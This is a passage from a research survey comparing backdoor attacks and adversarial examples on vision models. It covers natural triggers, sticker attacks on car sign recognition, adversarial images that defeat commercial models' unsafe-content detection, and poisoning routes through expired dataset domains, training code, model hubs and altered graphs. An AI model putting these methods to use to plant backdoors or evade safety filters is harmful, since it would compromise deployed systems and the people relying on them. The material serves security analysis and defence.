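Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say in their comparison table that a universal adversarial pattern cannot also be small. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues found patterns that are both universal and small, at least by the standards of ordinary backdoor triggers. They searched 54 models that other people had trained normally, 40 for images and 14 for text, and found 315 triggers, at least one in every model. They call these "inherent backdoors", but "natural triggers" is a clearer name because nobody planted them.

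Their most striking example is a patch for VGG16, a widely used image classifier they downloaded from the official PyTorch website. The patch covers 0.9% of the image, about 22 by 22 pixels, and makes the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. A planted trigger they show for comparison covers 4.6% of the image.

To find such a patch, the attacker needs the model and a few hundred images. Tao and colleagues used 300 images for most searches on ImageNet models and 100 for most searches on CIFAR-10 models. On 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best patch for each succeeded 88% of the time on average. This figure somewhat overstates an attacker's chances, because Tao and colleagues tried several target classes for each model and reported the highest rate. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer may do worse. Some types of trigger also have no natural counterpart.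 Slight warps of the image's geometry work as planted triggers, but without planting they averaged only 31.5%.

Natural triggers can transfer between models too. Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random selections of 80% of the same data and computed a patch for each. The patches succeeded 81% to 96% of the time on the other two models. They conclude that the dataset is an important cause, since models trained on similar images pick up similar accidental regularities. An attacker who knows which public dataset a company uses might therefore compute a working patch without seeing the company's model.

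These tests show that the same pattern can work on many images even without a planted backdoor. They used software to alter image files, so they don't measure how well a small natural trigger would work when photographed.

### Stickers on real signs

Researchers once made very optimistic claims about adversarial road signs. In 2018, *DARTS* reported success rates above 90% in drive-by tests on a classifier that the signs were not designed for. Those rates were for the best-performing sign, and one of the other attacks reached only 33%.

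The best test on commercial products found a much lower success rate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rented or borrowed four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024 that recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs or both. They reproduced three published sticker attacks meant to hide a sign from the software, computing each on two public detectors. They tried each version on every suitable pairing of car and sign, three times each, at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tried their attacks on unfamiliar research models.

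The other two combinations hid a stop sign from the same car every time, although the original papers had reported transfer rates of only 19% and 46% for these methods. The method with the highest published rate, 90%, fooled none of the cars. Success against research models therefore poorly predicted which attack would work on a product.

Wang and colleagues think memory is one major reason for the failures. When they showed each of the four cars a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, three kept it in memory until they drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed every time the software could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, the chance that it hides the sign throughout the approach is only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work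 only once, so even with a 10% chance each time, its overall chance of success is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation. All six attacks failed on the fourth car, which had no memory for stop signs, and both successful combinations were against a car that had such memory. Unfamiliar software probably matters as well.

These results don't show that backdoors work better than adversarial examples on cars. Wang and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and the trials of backdoored sign detectors used research models. Against the detectors they were designed for, the three sticker attacks had success rates of 61%, 85% and 99%, roughly the range reported for backdoored detectors on real signs. A planted backdoor wouldn't need to transfer to unfamiliar software, but one that hides signs would still have to overcome the car's memory of signs it has already detected. *Experimental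 Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites evidence that attacks which make a detector miss over 70% of objects can still have no effect on a complete driving system.

Newer laboratory results are mixed. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that stickers along the edges of signs had success rates of up to 74% on networks other than the one under attack, though the attack transferred poorly to one older network design. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers attached two printed bars to a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary networks classified it correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and networks trained with a new method did so in 12. The bars covered about 19% of the sign, so a passer-by would notice them more easily than a Post-it note.

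### Uploaded images

Adversarial attackers do much better when they can upload a file. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered images so that commercial models would describe a different picture. They computed the changes on three public CLIP encoders, without querying the target models. Across ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method under their test conditions.

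The attack counts as successful here if another language model compares descriptions of the altered image and the target picture and scores their similarity above 0.5. That is looser than requiring one exact class. But Nie and colleagues also tested a task with a clear right answer, deciding whether an image contained unsafe content. The attack reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter like this therefore has little reason to plant a backdoor first.

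The attacker has to compute a new change for every image, and the change must be fairly strong. The main setting allowed each pixel value to move by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Lowering the limit to 8 levels reduced average success on six of the models from 81.4% to 47.7%. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025), which tried to make models produce incoherent or false descriptions, weak changes did not carry over to commercial models. People also notice some of the stronger changes. In a test reported by *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants judged that about 30% of images altered by up to 16 levels had been tampered with.

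Adversarial examples continue to work on new models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows altered images misleading GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary web interfaces. These are selected examples and don't give a success rate. A backdoor, by contrast, may disappear when the developer trains the next model on different data.

### Substitute triggers

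*Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2021) shows that, for common types of backdoor, anyone with a copy of the model and some test images can make a working trigger without knowing the original. An attacker who plants such a backdoor therefore can't count on being the only one able to use it.

Sun and colleagues put a denoising network in front of the backdoored classifier and averaged its outputs over noisy copies of each image. This makes the classifier more robust, and adversarial examples for a robust classifier tend to contain features that a person can recognise. The strong adversarial examples they computed for the combined system contained patches of unusual colour. A person then cropped one of these patches, or copied its colours into a new patch, and pasted the result onto other images.

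Sun and colleagues compared substitute triggers with the attacker's own on classifiers poisoned by three methods, which were BadNets and those of Turner and colleagues and of Saha and colleagues. They tested each method on classifiers with two classes and with more, and in all six cases they found a substitute that beat the original. On an ImageNet classifier with a BadNets backdoor, the best substitute succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's trigger. One substitute that looked nothing like the original black-and-white trigger succeeded 88.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the original. The comparison favours the substitutes a little, because Sun and colleagues report the best of several.

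When Sun and colleagues applied the method to a classifier without a backdoor, two sample patches caused errors on only 8.0% and 1.8% of images. They conclude that the method does not easily break clean classifiers. Tao and colleagues, however, found natural triggers in every clean model they searched. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues cropped a patch from a single altered image, whereas Tao and colleagues optimised each pattern over a hundred images or more. Poisoning apparently makes it easy to find a weakness that would otherwise take a careful search.

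Other people can use a backdoor that one person planted, which makes the victim's position worse and reduces what the attacker gains from tampering. The signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues would keep other people out, but Kaneko's proof implies that nobody can install them by poisoning labels.

### Would backdoors outlast a cure?

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to persist even if adversarial examples were fixed, because networks are meant to treat inputs with certain properties differently. A network learns to link a yellow sticker to "speed limit" in the same way it learns to link a red octagon to "stop".

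Some defences against adversarial examples can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a model's answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that such a model is also safe from any trigger below that size. The proof doesn't extend to a pair of sunglasses or a large sticker, which change the image far more. The argument of Gu and colleagues therefore holds for visible objects but not for triggers small enough for the proof to cover.

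The most common practical defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model to classify them correctly. Weng, Lee and Wu found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training can make backdoors easier to plant. They used a deliberately weak clean-label attack, which adds a small patch to images of the target class without changing their labels. They trained one network normally and another adversarially on the same poisoned data.

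| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Attack success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

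Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features the networks learn. A normally trained network relies partly on faint patterns that people can't see and that an adversarial change can easily destroy. Adversarial training pushes the network towards features that survive small changes, such as clear shapes. A conspicuous patch that always appears with the same label is one of these features. Maps of which pixels influenced the answers support this explanation. But adversarial training also made a trigger created by removing the blue from a small area more effective, and people would not find that trigger obvious.

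A defence with a mathematical guarantee also raised the backdoor's success rate, from 36.3% to 92.4% on MNIST. This is consistent with the guarantee, because it covers only limited changes to each pixel value, and a patch can replace a few pixels completely.

Weng and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 5% of the training examples, all from the target class. For ImageNet this presumably means 5% of the target class, since one class out of 1,000 has only about 0.1% of the images. The trade-off matters less to an attacker who can use wrong labels. In the same paper, mislabelled images with a small patch had a success rate of 98.1% on a normally trained ImageNet model, so adversarial training could raise it only slightly. Adversarial training mainly helps attackers whose labels have to look right, so it removes part of the weakness that Schwarzschild and colleagues found in clean-label attacks.

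Adversarial training also weakens some defences against backdoors and strengthens others. Two methods that search the training data for poisoned images found only about half of them on adversarially trained networks. However, a defence that reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model (trigger inversion) and then trains the model to ignore it worked better on adversarially trained networks than on normally trained ones. After this defence was applied against a complex trigger on ImageNet, the attack's success rate was 4.0% in the adversarially trained model and 39.8% in the normally trained one. In both comparisons, the type of poisoning differed as well as the type of training, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

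Adversarial training doesn't reliably remove natural triggers. Tao and colleagues tested ImageNet models adversarially trained against only small image changes and still found patches that succeeded more than 70% of the time. Training against much larger changes forced the attacker to use a conspicuously large patch but lowered clean accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%.

### When each attack is cheaper

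A backdoor has a high fixed cost, the cost of getting into the training pipeline, and then costs almost nothing to use. An adversarial example made for one image has a low fixed cost and a further cost each time. If the fixed costs are $C_b$ and $C_a$ and the costs per use are $c_b$ and $c_a$, the backdoor is cheaper after $n$ uses when

$$n > \frac{C_b - C_a}{c_a - c_b}.$$

If each adversarial example takes a few minutes to compute, $n$ has to be very large before reuse alone justifies a break-in or a bribe. Reuse gives the backdoor no advantage over a universal patch, which can also be reused without further computation.

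Adversarial examples take less effort than backdoors for an attacker who can upload files, has no access to the training process, and loses little if an attempt fails, such as someone trying to get pictures past a moderation filter. They are also easier for an attacker who has the exact model, for example because the victim uses a public one unchanged, and doesn't mind displaying an odd-looking patch.

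A backdoor becomes easier than an adversarial example when the attacker already has access to the training data but not to the finished model or a close copy of it. It also has an advantage when the attack must work on the first try, through a camera, with an object that nobody would question. The employee with an accomplice at the photography contractor is in this position. He has one chance at the door and can't carry a printed pattern past a guard, and his accomplice already handles the photographs.

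## Audits of who could reach the training pipeline

The employee in the sunglasses example could use a backdoor only because his accomplice handled the company's training photographs. Any attacker needs access to the pipeline, and what he can do depends on which stage he can reach. The table covers the pipeline from the raw images to the device that runs the finished model.

| Possible attacker | Controls | Cannot see or choose | Ordinary safeguard |
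|---|---|---|---|
| Host of web images | The picture a user gets from an address in a dataset's list | The caption in a published list, and who trains on it | Comparing each picture with a checksum from the time of collection |
| Data contributor | The pictures they supply, and often the labels | The rest of the data and the finished model | Inspecting a sample from each contributor |
| Labeller | The labels on other people's pictures | Which pictures they receive | Having two people label each picture independently |
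| Insider | Whatever the job gives access to | Sometimes nothing | Limited access, records of changes, a second person's approval |
| Author of training code | How the program computes the loss | The data and the finished model | Code review |
| Outsourced trainer | The data, the training and the weights | The user's private test images | Training in-house |
| Publisher of a pre-trained model | The starting weights | The user's task, data and fine-tuning | Using only publishers with a reputation to lose |
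| Anyone able to replace a model file | What the user receives or the device runs | Often the details of the original training | Comparing the file with a trusted checksum |

The main audits cover web images and downloadable models, which anyone can inspect. Outsiders can't easily check what labellers and employees do inside a company.

### Web images on expired domains

The largest image datasets are lists of web addresses for pictures, each with a caption. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the compilers don't distribute the pictures. Users download them themselves, sometimes years after the list was compiled. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address.

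Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could have taken over in this way. In May 2022 and again in August, they looked up every domain from two places, and they counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. The table gives their results for eight of the datasets. The last column is the share for sale multiplied by the dataset's size.

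| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | About 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | About 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | About 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% | About 14,000 |
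| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | About 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% | About 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | About 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | About 190 |

Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

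At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. The dataset is about as large as the one OpenAI used for CLIP. Carlini and Terzis's experiments did not settle whether a backdoor in a dataset of that size would take 300 poisoned pairs or 40,000, but $60 would have covered either number.

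An attacker who buys the cheapest domains can't rewrite the captions in the dataset's list, so he has to look for ones that already mention his target class. To test how much this restriction matters, Carlini and colleagues chose ten classes that appeared in several captions on domains for sale, replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-style model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the target class in 60% of cases. In a second test, which tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe, the success rate was above 90%. Both tests used targeted poisoning without a trigger, so they don't measure a backdoor's success rate.

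The three face datasets label each picture with a person's name, which is closer to what someone attacking a face-recognition door would need. A thousand dollars would have bought about 4,400 pictures in VGG Face, and Chen and colleagues needed only 57 for their sunglasses backdoor. But all 57 would have to carry the same name, and the datasets mostly contain celebrities, so they are unlikely to include the chief executive of an ordinary company.

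### Did anyone download or exploit them?

An attacker who buys a domain reaches only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests without serving any pictures. They counted an internet address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled in that dataset, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for those pictures. By this strict measure, they counted more than 800 downloads across the ten datasets in six months. The requests don't show what the downloaders did with the data, and many of them were presumably researchers who never put a model into use.

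The same team checked whether anyone had already carried out the attack by looking for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. Among CC-3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, and it belonged to a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images on 4.2 million domains had changed at least slightly by August 2022. The team examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious.

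This is fairly good evidence that nobody had made a large, crude attack of this kind on either dataset by 2022. A small attack on a domain outside the sample could have escaped notice. The search would also have missed an original owner who replaced his own pictures, because his domain would not have changed owners.

After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets began to publish checksums of their images. The six were CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three LAION datasets with more than a billion images each. A checksum is a short code computed from a file. These checksums use SHA-256, which makes it practically impossible to create a different file with the same code. The researchers also added a checksum verification option to img2dataset, the tool used for about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded.

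Users have a reason to leave checksum verification off. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A user who rejected every mismatch would lose 1.8 million images, most of which honest owners had presumably resized or saved in another format. FaceScrub and PubFig had checksums before the study, but among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no checksums.

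These measurements date from 2022 and 2023. Domains in an old list keep expiring, so the share for sale has probably grown. Someone who verifies checksums is safe from this attack however large that share is, as long as the checksums were computed from the original pictures.

### Contributors, labellers and insiders

An attacker who posts a picture before a dataset's compilers collect it can also write its caption, but can't be sure they will include it. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia is a partial exception. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but many datasets use official copies of the encyclopedia made at predictable times, and a bad edit made just before an article is copied stays in the copy. Without making any edits, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. That estimate ignores editing limits and bans, which would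 probably stop the attacker much earlier. This route matters mainly for language models, though some image datasets also list pictures from Wikipedia articles. Copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until moderators have reviewed recent edits, would make the attack much harder.

Many companies don't use any web images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that poisoning isn't feasible when the operator trusts the data, generates it internally or collects it with secure cameras. Those conditions keep strangers out, but a contractor whom the company wrongly trusts could still poison the data, as in the face-recognition example.

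A labeller usually can't alter the pictures. To plant a backdoor with labels alone, she needs pictures that already contain a suitable object, which Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues think popular datasets often include. Suppose 250 pictures in a dataset of 50,000 show such an object. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry needed 75 mislabelled images in a dataset of that size, so a labeller who receives pictures at random would have to handle about 30% of the dataset to mislabel enough of them. If a second person labels each picture independently, all 75 will show up as disagreements.

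An insider who runs the training can do nearly everything an outsourced trainer can, and may also have access to the acceptance test. If the company keeps records of who changed which files, he leaves traces in them. He may not need a backdoor at all. An employee who administers the face-recognition door could simply add himself to the list of people it admits, though the entry would be obvious. Since a backdoor adds no entry, it makes sense mainly for an insider who expects somebody to check the list.

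### Training code

Developers seldom write all of their own training software. A face recognition project may combine open-source libraries, modules from commercial suppliers and the developers' own code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the code that computes the loss. The altered code creates poisoned examples during training, so inspecting the stored dataset would not reveal the attack.

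In a blind backdoor attack, the attacker never sees the training data or the finished model. Even so, the attack barely reduced accuracy on ImageNet. A network trained from scratch classified 65.3% of clean images correctly with or without the backdoor. A network that started from pre-trained weights scored 69.1% without a backdoor, 68.9% with a single-pixel trigger and 68.7% with a toy as the trigger. In each case, the backdoored network gave the attacker's chosen label for about 99% of triggered images. A backdoor that made a face-counting model identify four particular people was less reliable. It was correct 62% of the time, and the model's accuracy at counting faces fell from 87.3% to 86.9%.

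The attacker has to know roughly what the images will look like, since a white pixel is a useless trigger in pictures of the Arctic. Unless he has another source of information, he also can't tell which products contain a model trained with his code, or whether the backdoor works in any of them. The attack therefore suits someone who would accept any of a large number of victims better than someone targeting a particular door or car. This fits the judgement of Gao and colleagues that poisoned code could reach the most people.

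Code review is the obvious safeguard, because anyone can read the malicious lines. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote their paper, it was also the only protection open-source machine-learning libraries had. The automatic tests in three of the most popular libraries checked the format of the loss but not whether its value was correct. Making poisoned examples also takes extra time and memory, but developers will notice this only if they know how much their training normally uses.

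### Outsourced trainers

The trainer in the BadNets threat model has more power than anyone else in the table except some insiders, but it is less clear how many people use such a trainer. Gu and colleagues support their scenario with the demand for rented computers. Two days before the 2017 deadline of the largest machine-learning conference, the price of one of Amazon's 16-processor machines reached the maximum of $144 an hour. The price shows that many researchers rented machines, but researchers who do so usually run their own programs on them. To plant a backdoor, the provider's staff would have to interfere secretly with a customer's job, while a contractor hired to deliver finished weights could plant one during training.

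A contractor who can edit a finished model's weights doesn't need poisoned data to plant a backdoor. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) did this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, testing four types of network on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces of public figures. The models gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 96% of images with the trigger, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 3 percentage points at most. On the face model, small patterns in the corner of the image had no effect because the training photographs showed no faces there, so they used a watermark instead. Wenger and colleagues had the same difficulty with earrings at the edge of the face.

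Hong and colleagues needed only a few images similar to the training data, so someone who has never trained a good model could also use their method. An attacker could alter someone else's published model and offer the copy under his own name or one similar to the original publisher's. A 3-point loss of accuracy might reveal the change to a user who compares the two models, but a user who knows the original has little reason to download the copy.

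### The Caffe Model Zoo in 2017

Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained pre-trained models at the time. The most popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that offered 39 models, mostly for image recognition. Each model usually had a linked page with a description, a checksum using the older SHA-1 method, and the address of the weights, which were usually on another server.

An attacker could have edited the wiki to add a model or redirect a link, broken into a server that stored weights, or replaced a file on its way to the user if the connection wasn't encrypted. A checksum protects against the last two if the user checks the file against it, but not against a wiki edit, because the attacker can list the checksum of his own file on the page.

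Twenty-two of the linked pages gave no checksum, so users couldn't check their downloads against one. For one well-known model, Network in Network, the listed checksum didn't match the file. Its page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues think the mismatch was probably harmless, and that the model's author had updated the file but forgotten to update the checksum.

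BadNets concludes that users are unlikely to detect tampering even when it changes a model's checksum. One model is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the lack of reports about its mismatched checksum is still informative, because Caffe's own download program checked files correctly and should have reported the error. Most people probably either downloaded the file by hand without checking it or saw the error and ignored it.

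A backdoored model in the zoo could also have reached people who didn't use Caffe, because programs existed to convert Caffe models for at least six other systems, including TensorFlow and Apple's Core ML. The audit examined opportunities for tampering, and Gu and colleagues did not report finding a backdoor in any of the 39 models.

### Model hubs today

Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, has largely replaced the zoo. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 2 million models on Hugging Face, about 50,000 times as many as Caffe's 39. That is too many to examine by hand, so recent studies rely mostly on information that publishers provide.

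*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, in which publishers disclosed the training datasets for only 14%. Users of the rest can't tell from the description whether the data came from a source that strangers could have poisoned. Even a publisher who names a respectable dataset could have edited the weights after training, as Hong and colleagues did.

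Several people may also have trained a model before it is downloaded. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on Hugging Face are of models derived from another model in two or more rounds. Anyone who downloads one of these has to trust the original trainer and whoever carried out each later round, since any of them could have planted a backdoor. A later round may also weaken an existing backdoor, as fine-tuning did in the experiment with Swedish traffic signs, so the risk doesn't simply add up with each round.

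Counts of models probably overstate how exposed users are, because downloads are very uneven. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that the few models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those given to scientific papers, get 29 times as many downloads as models without one. It suggests that the identifier makes a model look more trustworthy, or that people choose models already popular and well documented. A backdoored model from an unknown publisher might stay on the hub for years with hardly any users. An attacker would do better to take over a popular publisher's account, which requires an ordinary break-in.

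These figures, the best available, measure documentation and the number of steps behind a model. They show that provenance is often unclear on today's hubs, but not what share of models lack a digital signature or how many someone has tampered with.

### Malicious files and altered graphs

A model file can be harmful without containing a backdoor in the sense used here. Some formats, such as Pickle, can hold program code that runs as soon as the user opens the file. The code might steal passwords or install other software, even if the model never processes an image. A format that stores only numbers prevents this. Hugging Face developed one, safetensors, in 2022, but only 6.6% of the models released with weights used it, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

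Low adoption of safetensors is a reason to worry about malicious code, but it has no bearing on learned backdoors, which consist of ordinary weights and can be stored as easily in a safe format as in an unsafe one. For the same reason, a count of files with hidden code can't be used to estimate how many vision models have backdoors.

An attacker can also change a model's computation graph, the list of operations that turn an image into an answer. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) did this to a small network that detects whether a person is in view. They added operations that check for a red square in one corner and change the network's answer to "no person" if they find it. The BadNets attacker couldn't add a separate trigger detector, but someone who publishes a complete model can, because the user uses its design unchanged.

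The altered network kept its clean accuracy of 76.77%, and the trigger worked every time. Both results held after conversion to two other formats generally considered safe. Further training on clean data raised accuracy to 77.43% but left the backdoor intact, because training adjusts weights without removing operations.

Ring and Divyanshu compare the altered graph with a backdoor that they planted by fine-tuning on mislabelled images. Clean accuracy fell to 67.39%, and the trigger worked on 73.82% of images. After more training on clean data, the trigger worked on 35.68%. They describe this as more than halving the backdoor's effect, but the original network had scored 36.16% on the same test without a backdoor, so the extra training had apparently removed it completely. The comparison also makes the altered graph look better than it should, because most poisoned models in earlier experiments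 lost far less accuracy than theirs.

The trigger in the attack published by HiddenLayer, a security company, requires almost pure red in a few particular pixels. An attacker could put that into an uploaded file, but a red object in front of a camera would rarely produce it. Anyone who compares the graph with the original design can also see the added operations, and a user who builds the network from her own code and loads only the weights avoids them. HiddenLayer makes a scanner that it says can detect such changes.

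### Changes to a model already in use

The attackers described so far all act before the user accepts the model. Someone who can write to the device where the model runs can change it afterwards, when nobody may be planning to test it again. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) consider this the more serious danger in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, arguing that experts usually train models in well-protected environments, whereas ordinary people run them on their own devices.

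Their method replaces a narrow part of the network with one that responds to the trigger. The attacker has to know the network's design and have some similar images, but doesn't need to know the weights. More than 99% of triggered images got the attacker's answer on every type of network. The cost in clean accuracy varied a great deal. These are the median losses over ten attempts, in percentage points:

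| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.24 | 1.28 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 0.64 | – |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10), ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 3.45 | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.37 | 13.56 |

The 0.02-point loss of accuracy for VGG-16 cited in the paper's introduction was the best of the ten attempts. In the worst attempt on ResNet-110, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 27.9%, a drop any user would notice. The attacker chooses which part of the network to replace without knowing how much the network depends on it, so he can't predict how much accuracy it will lose.

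Large networks have spare capacity and lose little accuracy. The method does the most damage to the accuracy of MobileNet-V2, which has much less spare capacity and was designed for phones and other small devices. People are therefore most likely to run this kind of network on the unprotected devices Qi and colleagues have in mind. Accuracy also fell further with a trigger that works in front of a camera. That trigger succeeded in 75% of 28 photographs of real scenes, and it reduced the VGG-16 network's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 73.4% to 67.2%.

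The acceptance test offers no protection here, but everyday use offers some. A phone owner probably wouldn't notice a 1-point drop in accuracy, and might blame a 13-point drop on a bad update. An operator who kept running the same test images through the installed model would detect the larger drops.

An intruder who can rewrite files on a device can often do harm more directly than by planting a backdoor. If the device controls a door, the intruder may be able to make the door open for everyone. A backdoor is more attractive if the intruder wants the change to go unnoticed for a long time, and Qi and colleagues think that antivirus programs would probably ignore a modified model file. Comparing the file's checksum with that of the accepted version would expose the change, but an intruder with enough control over the device can alter the model as it loads into memory, leaving the stored file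 and its checksum unchanged.

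## Surveys of practitioners and records of incidents

Outsiders can count expired domains and undocumented models, but they can't see how many companies leave their training data open or build on a stranger's model. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who worked directly with AI models or the data for them about such practices.

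### What the practitioners reported

Grosse and colleagues recruited unpaid respondents from 21 April to 6 July 2023 through Twitter, LinkedIn, personal contacts and Slack groups for people in the field. They excluded anyone who said they only used products such as ChatGPT. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and respondents with several AI projects answered for one. The questions included whether third parties had access to the training data, the model's weights and its outputs, and how many queries an outsider could send.

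| Condition | What it would allow | Share of the 271 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have access to the training data | Poisoning | 6.6% |
| Outsiders have access to the training data and can send inputs | Planting a backdoor through the data and using it | 4.7% |
| Outsiders have the weights and can send inputs | Adversarial examples computed on the model itself (white-box) | 4.1% |
| Outsiders can send inputs, with or without the weights | Adversarial examples made without the weights (black-box) | 34.6% |
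| The company fine-tunes a third party's model | Inheriting a backdoor from that model | 48.1% |

Some of these groups are tiny. The 6.6% amounts to 18 people, and the difference between 4.7% and 4.1% is about two.

The 6.6% figure may overstate exposure to poisoning, because access to training data may only mean that outsiders can read it, for instance in a published dataset, whereas a poisoner has to change it. The figure also misses companies that restrict access to their data after strangers have already tampered with it on the web. Of the respondents who said that outsiders could not access their training data, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but about 42% took at least 1% of their data from such sources.

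The figures for inputs are also hard to apply to cameras. Someone who runs a face-recognition door might well answer that outsiders can't query the model, although anyone can do so by walking up to the camera.

### Data or a downloaded model

Adversarial examples look far more practical than backdoors if the attacker has to plant the backdoor through the company's training data. Black-box adversarial attacks were possible on 34.6% of systems, compared with 4.7% for backdoors. The order seems to reverse if the attacker can plant the backdoor in a model the company downloads, since 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned a downloaded model and only 24.3% used no third-party models.

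But the 48.1% is the share of companies that rely on somebody else's weights, whether or not an attacker could then show the model a trigger. Only 39.5% of respondents said that outsiders could query their model. If query access were independent of fine-tuning, about 19% of the sample would meet both conditions. That is still four times the figure for the data route, but less than the figure for black-box adversarial examples. The attacker must also have published or altered the model that the company picked, and the backdoor must survive the fine-tuning, which it mostly didn't in the experiment with Swedish traffic signs.

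The 34.6% also overstates exposure to black-box attacks. Many of these attacks work by trial and error, and most of those that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100. A backdoor attacker doesn't need trial queries or access to the outputs, so a planted trigger could also work on the 7.4% of systems that accepted outsiders' inputs but showed them no outputs.

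Fine-tuning a public model helps adversarial attackers too, because they can test their attacks on a model similar to the victim's. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) make this point in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* about vision systems built on networks trained on ImageNet. They add that attacks with such partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time in realistic tests, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

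An attacker targeting one particular company would usually find adversarial examples easier to attempt than backdoors. Someone who publishes or tampers with a popular model could reach many companies at once but would have little control over which ones. The same is true of poisoned training code, and 88.8% of respondents used open-source code.

### How much data papers give the attacker

Grosse and colleagues also compared the respondents' answers with 32 backdoor papers from an earlier review, which dealt mainly with vision. In 20 of the papers the attacker controlled 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other 12 less than 10%. Of the respondents, 30.3% took no training data from public sources, 20.4% took less than 10%, and at most 10.7% took between 10% and 30%. The last figure is an estimate, because the questionnaire offered no answer between 15% and 25%. They conclude that most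 of these papers studied a situation that is rare in practice.

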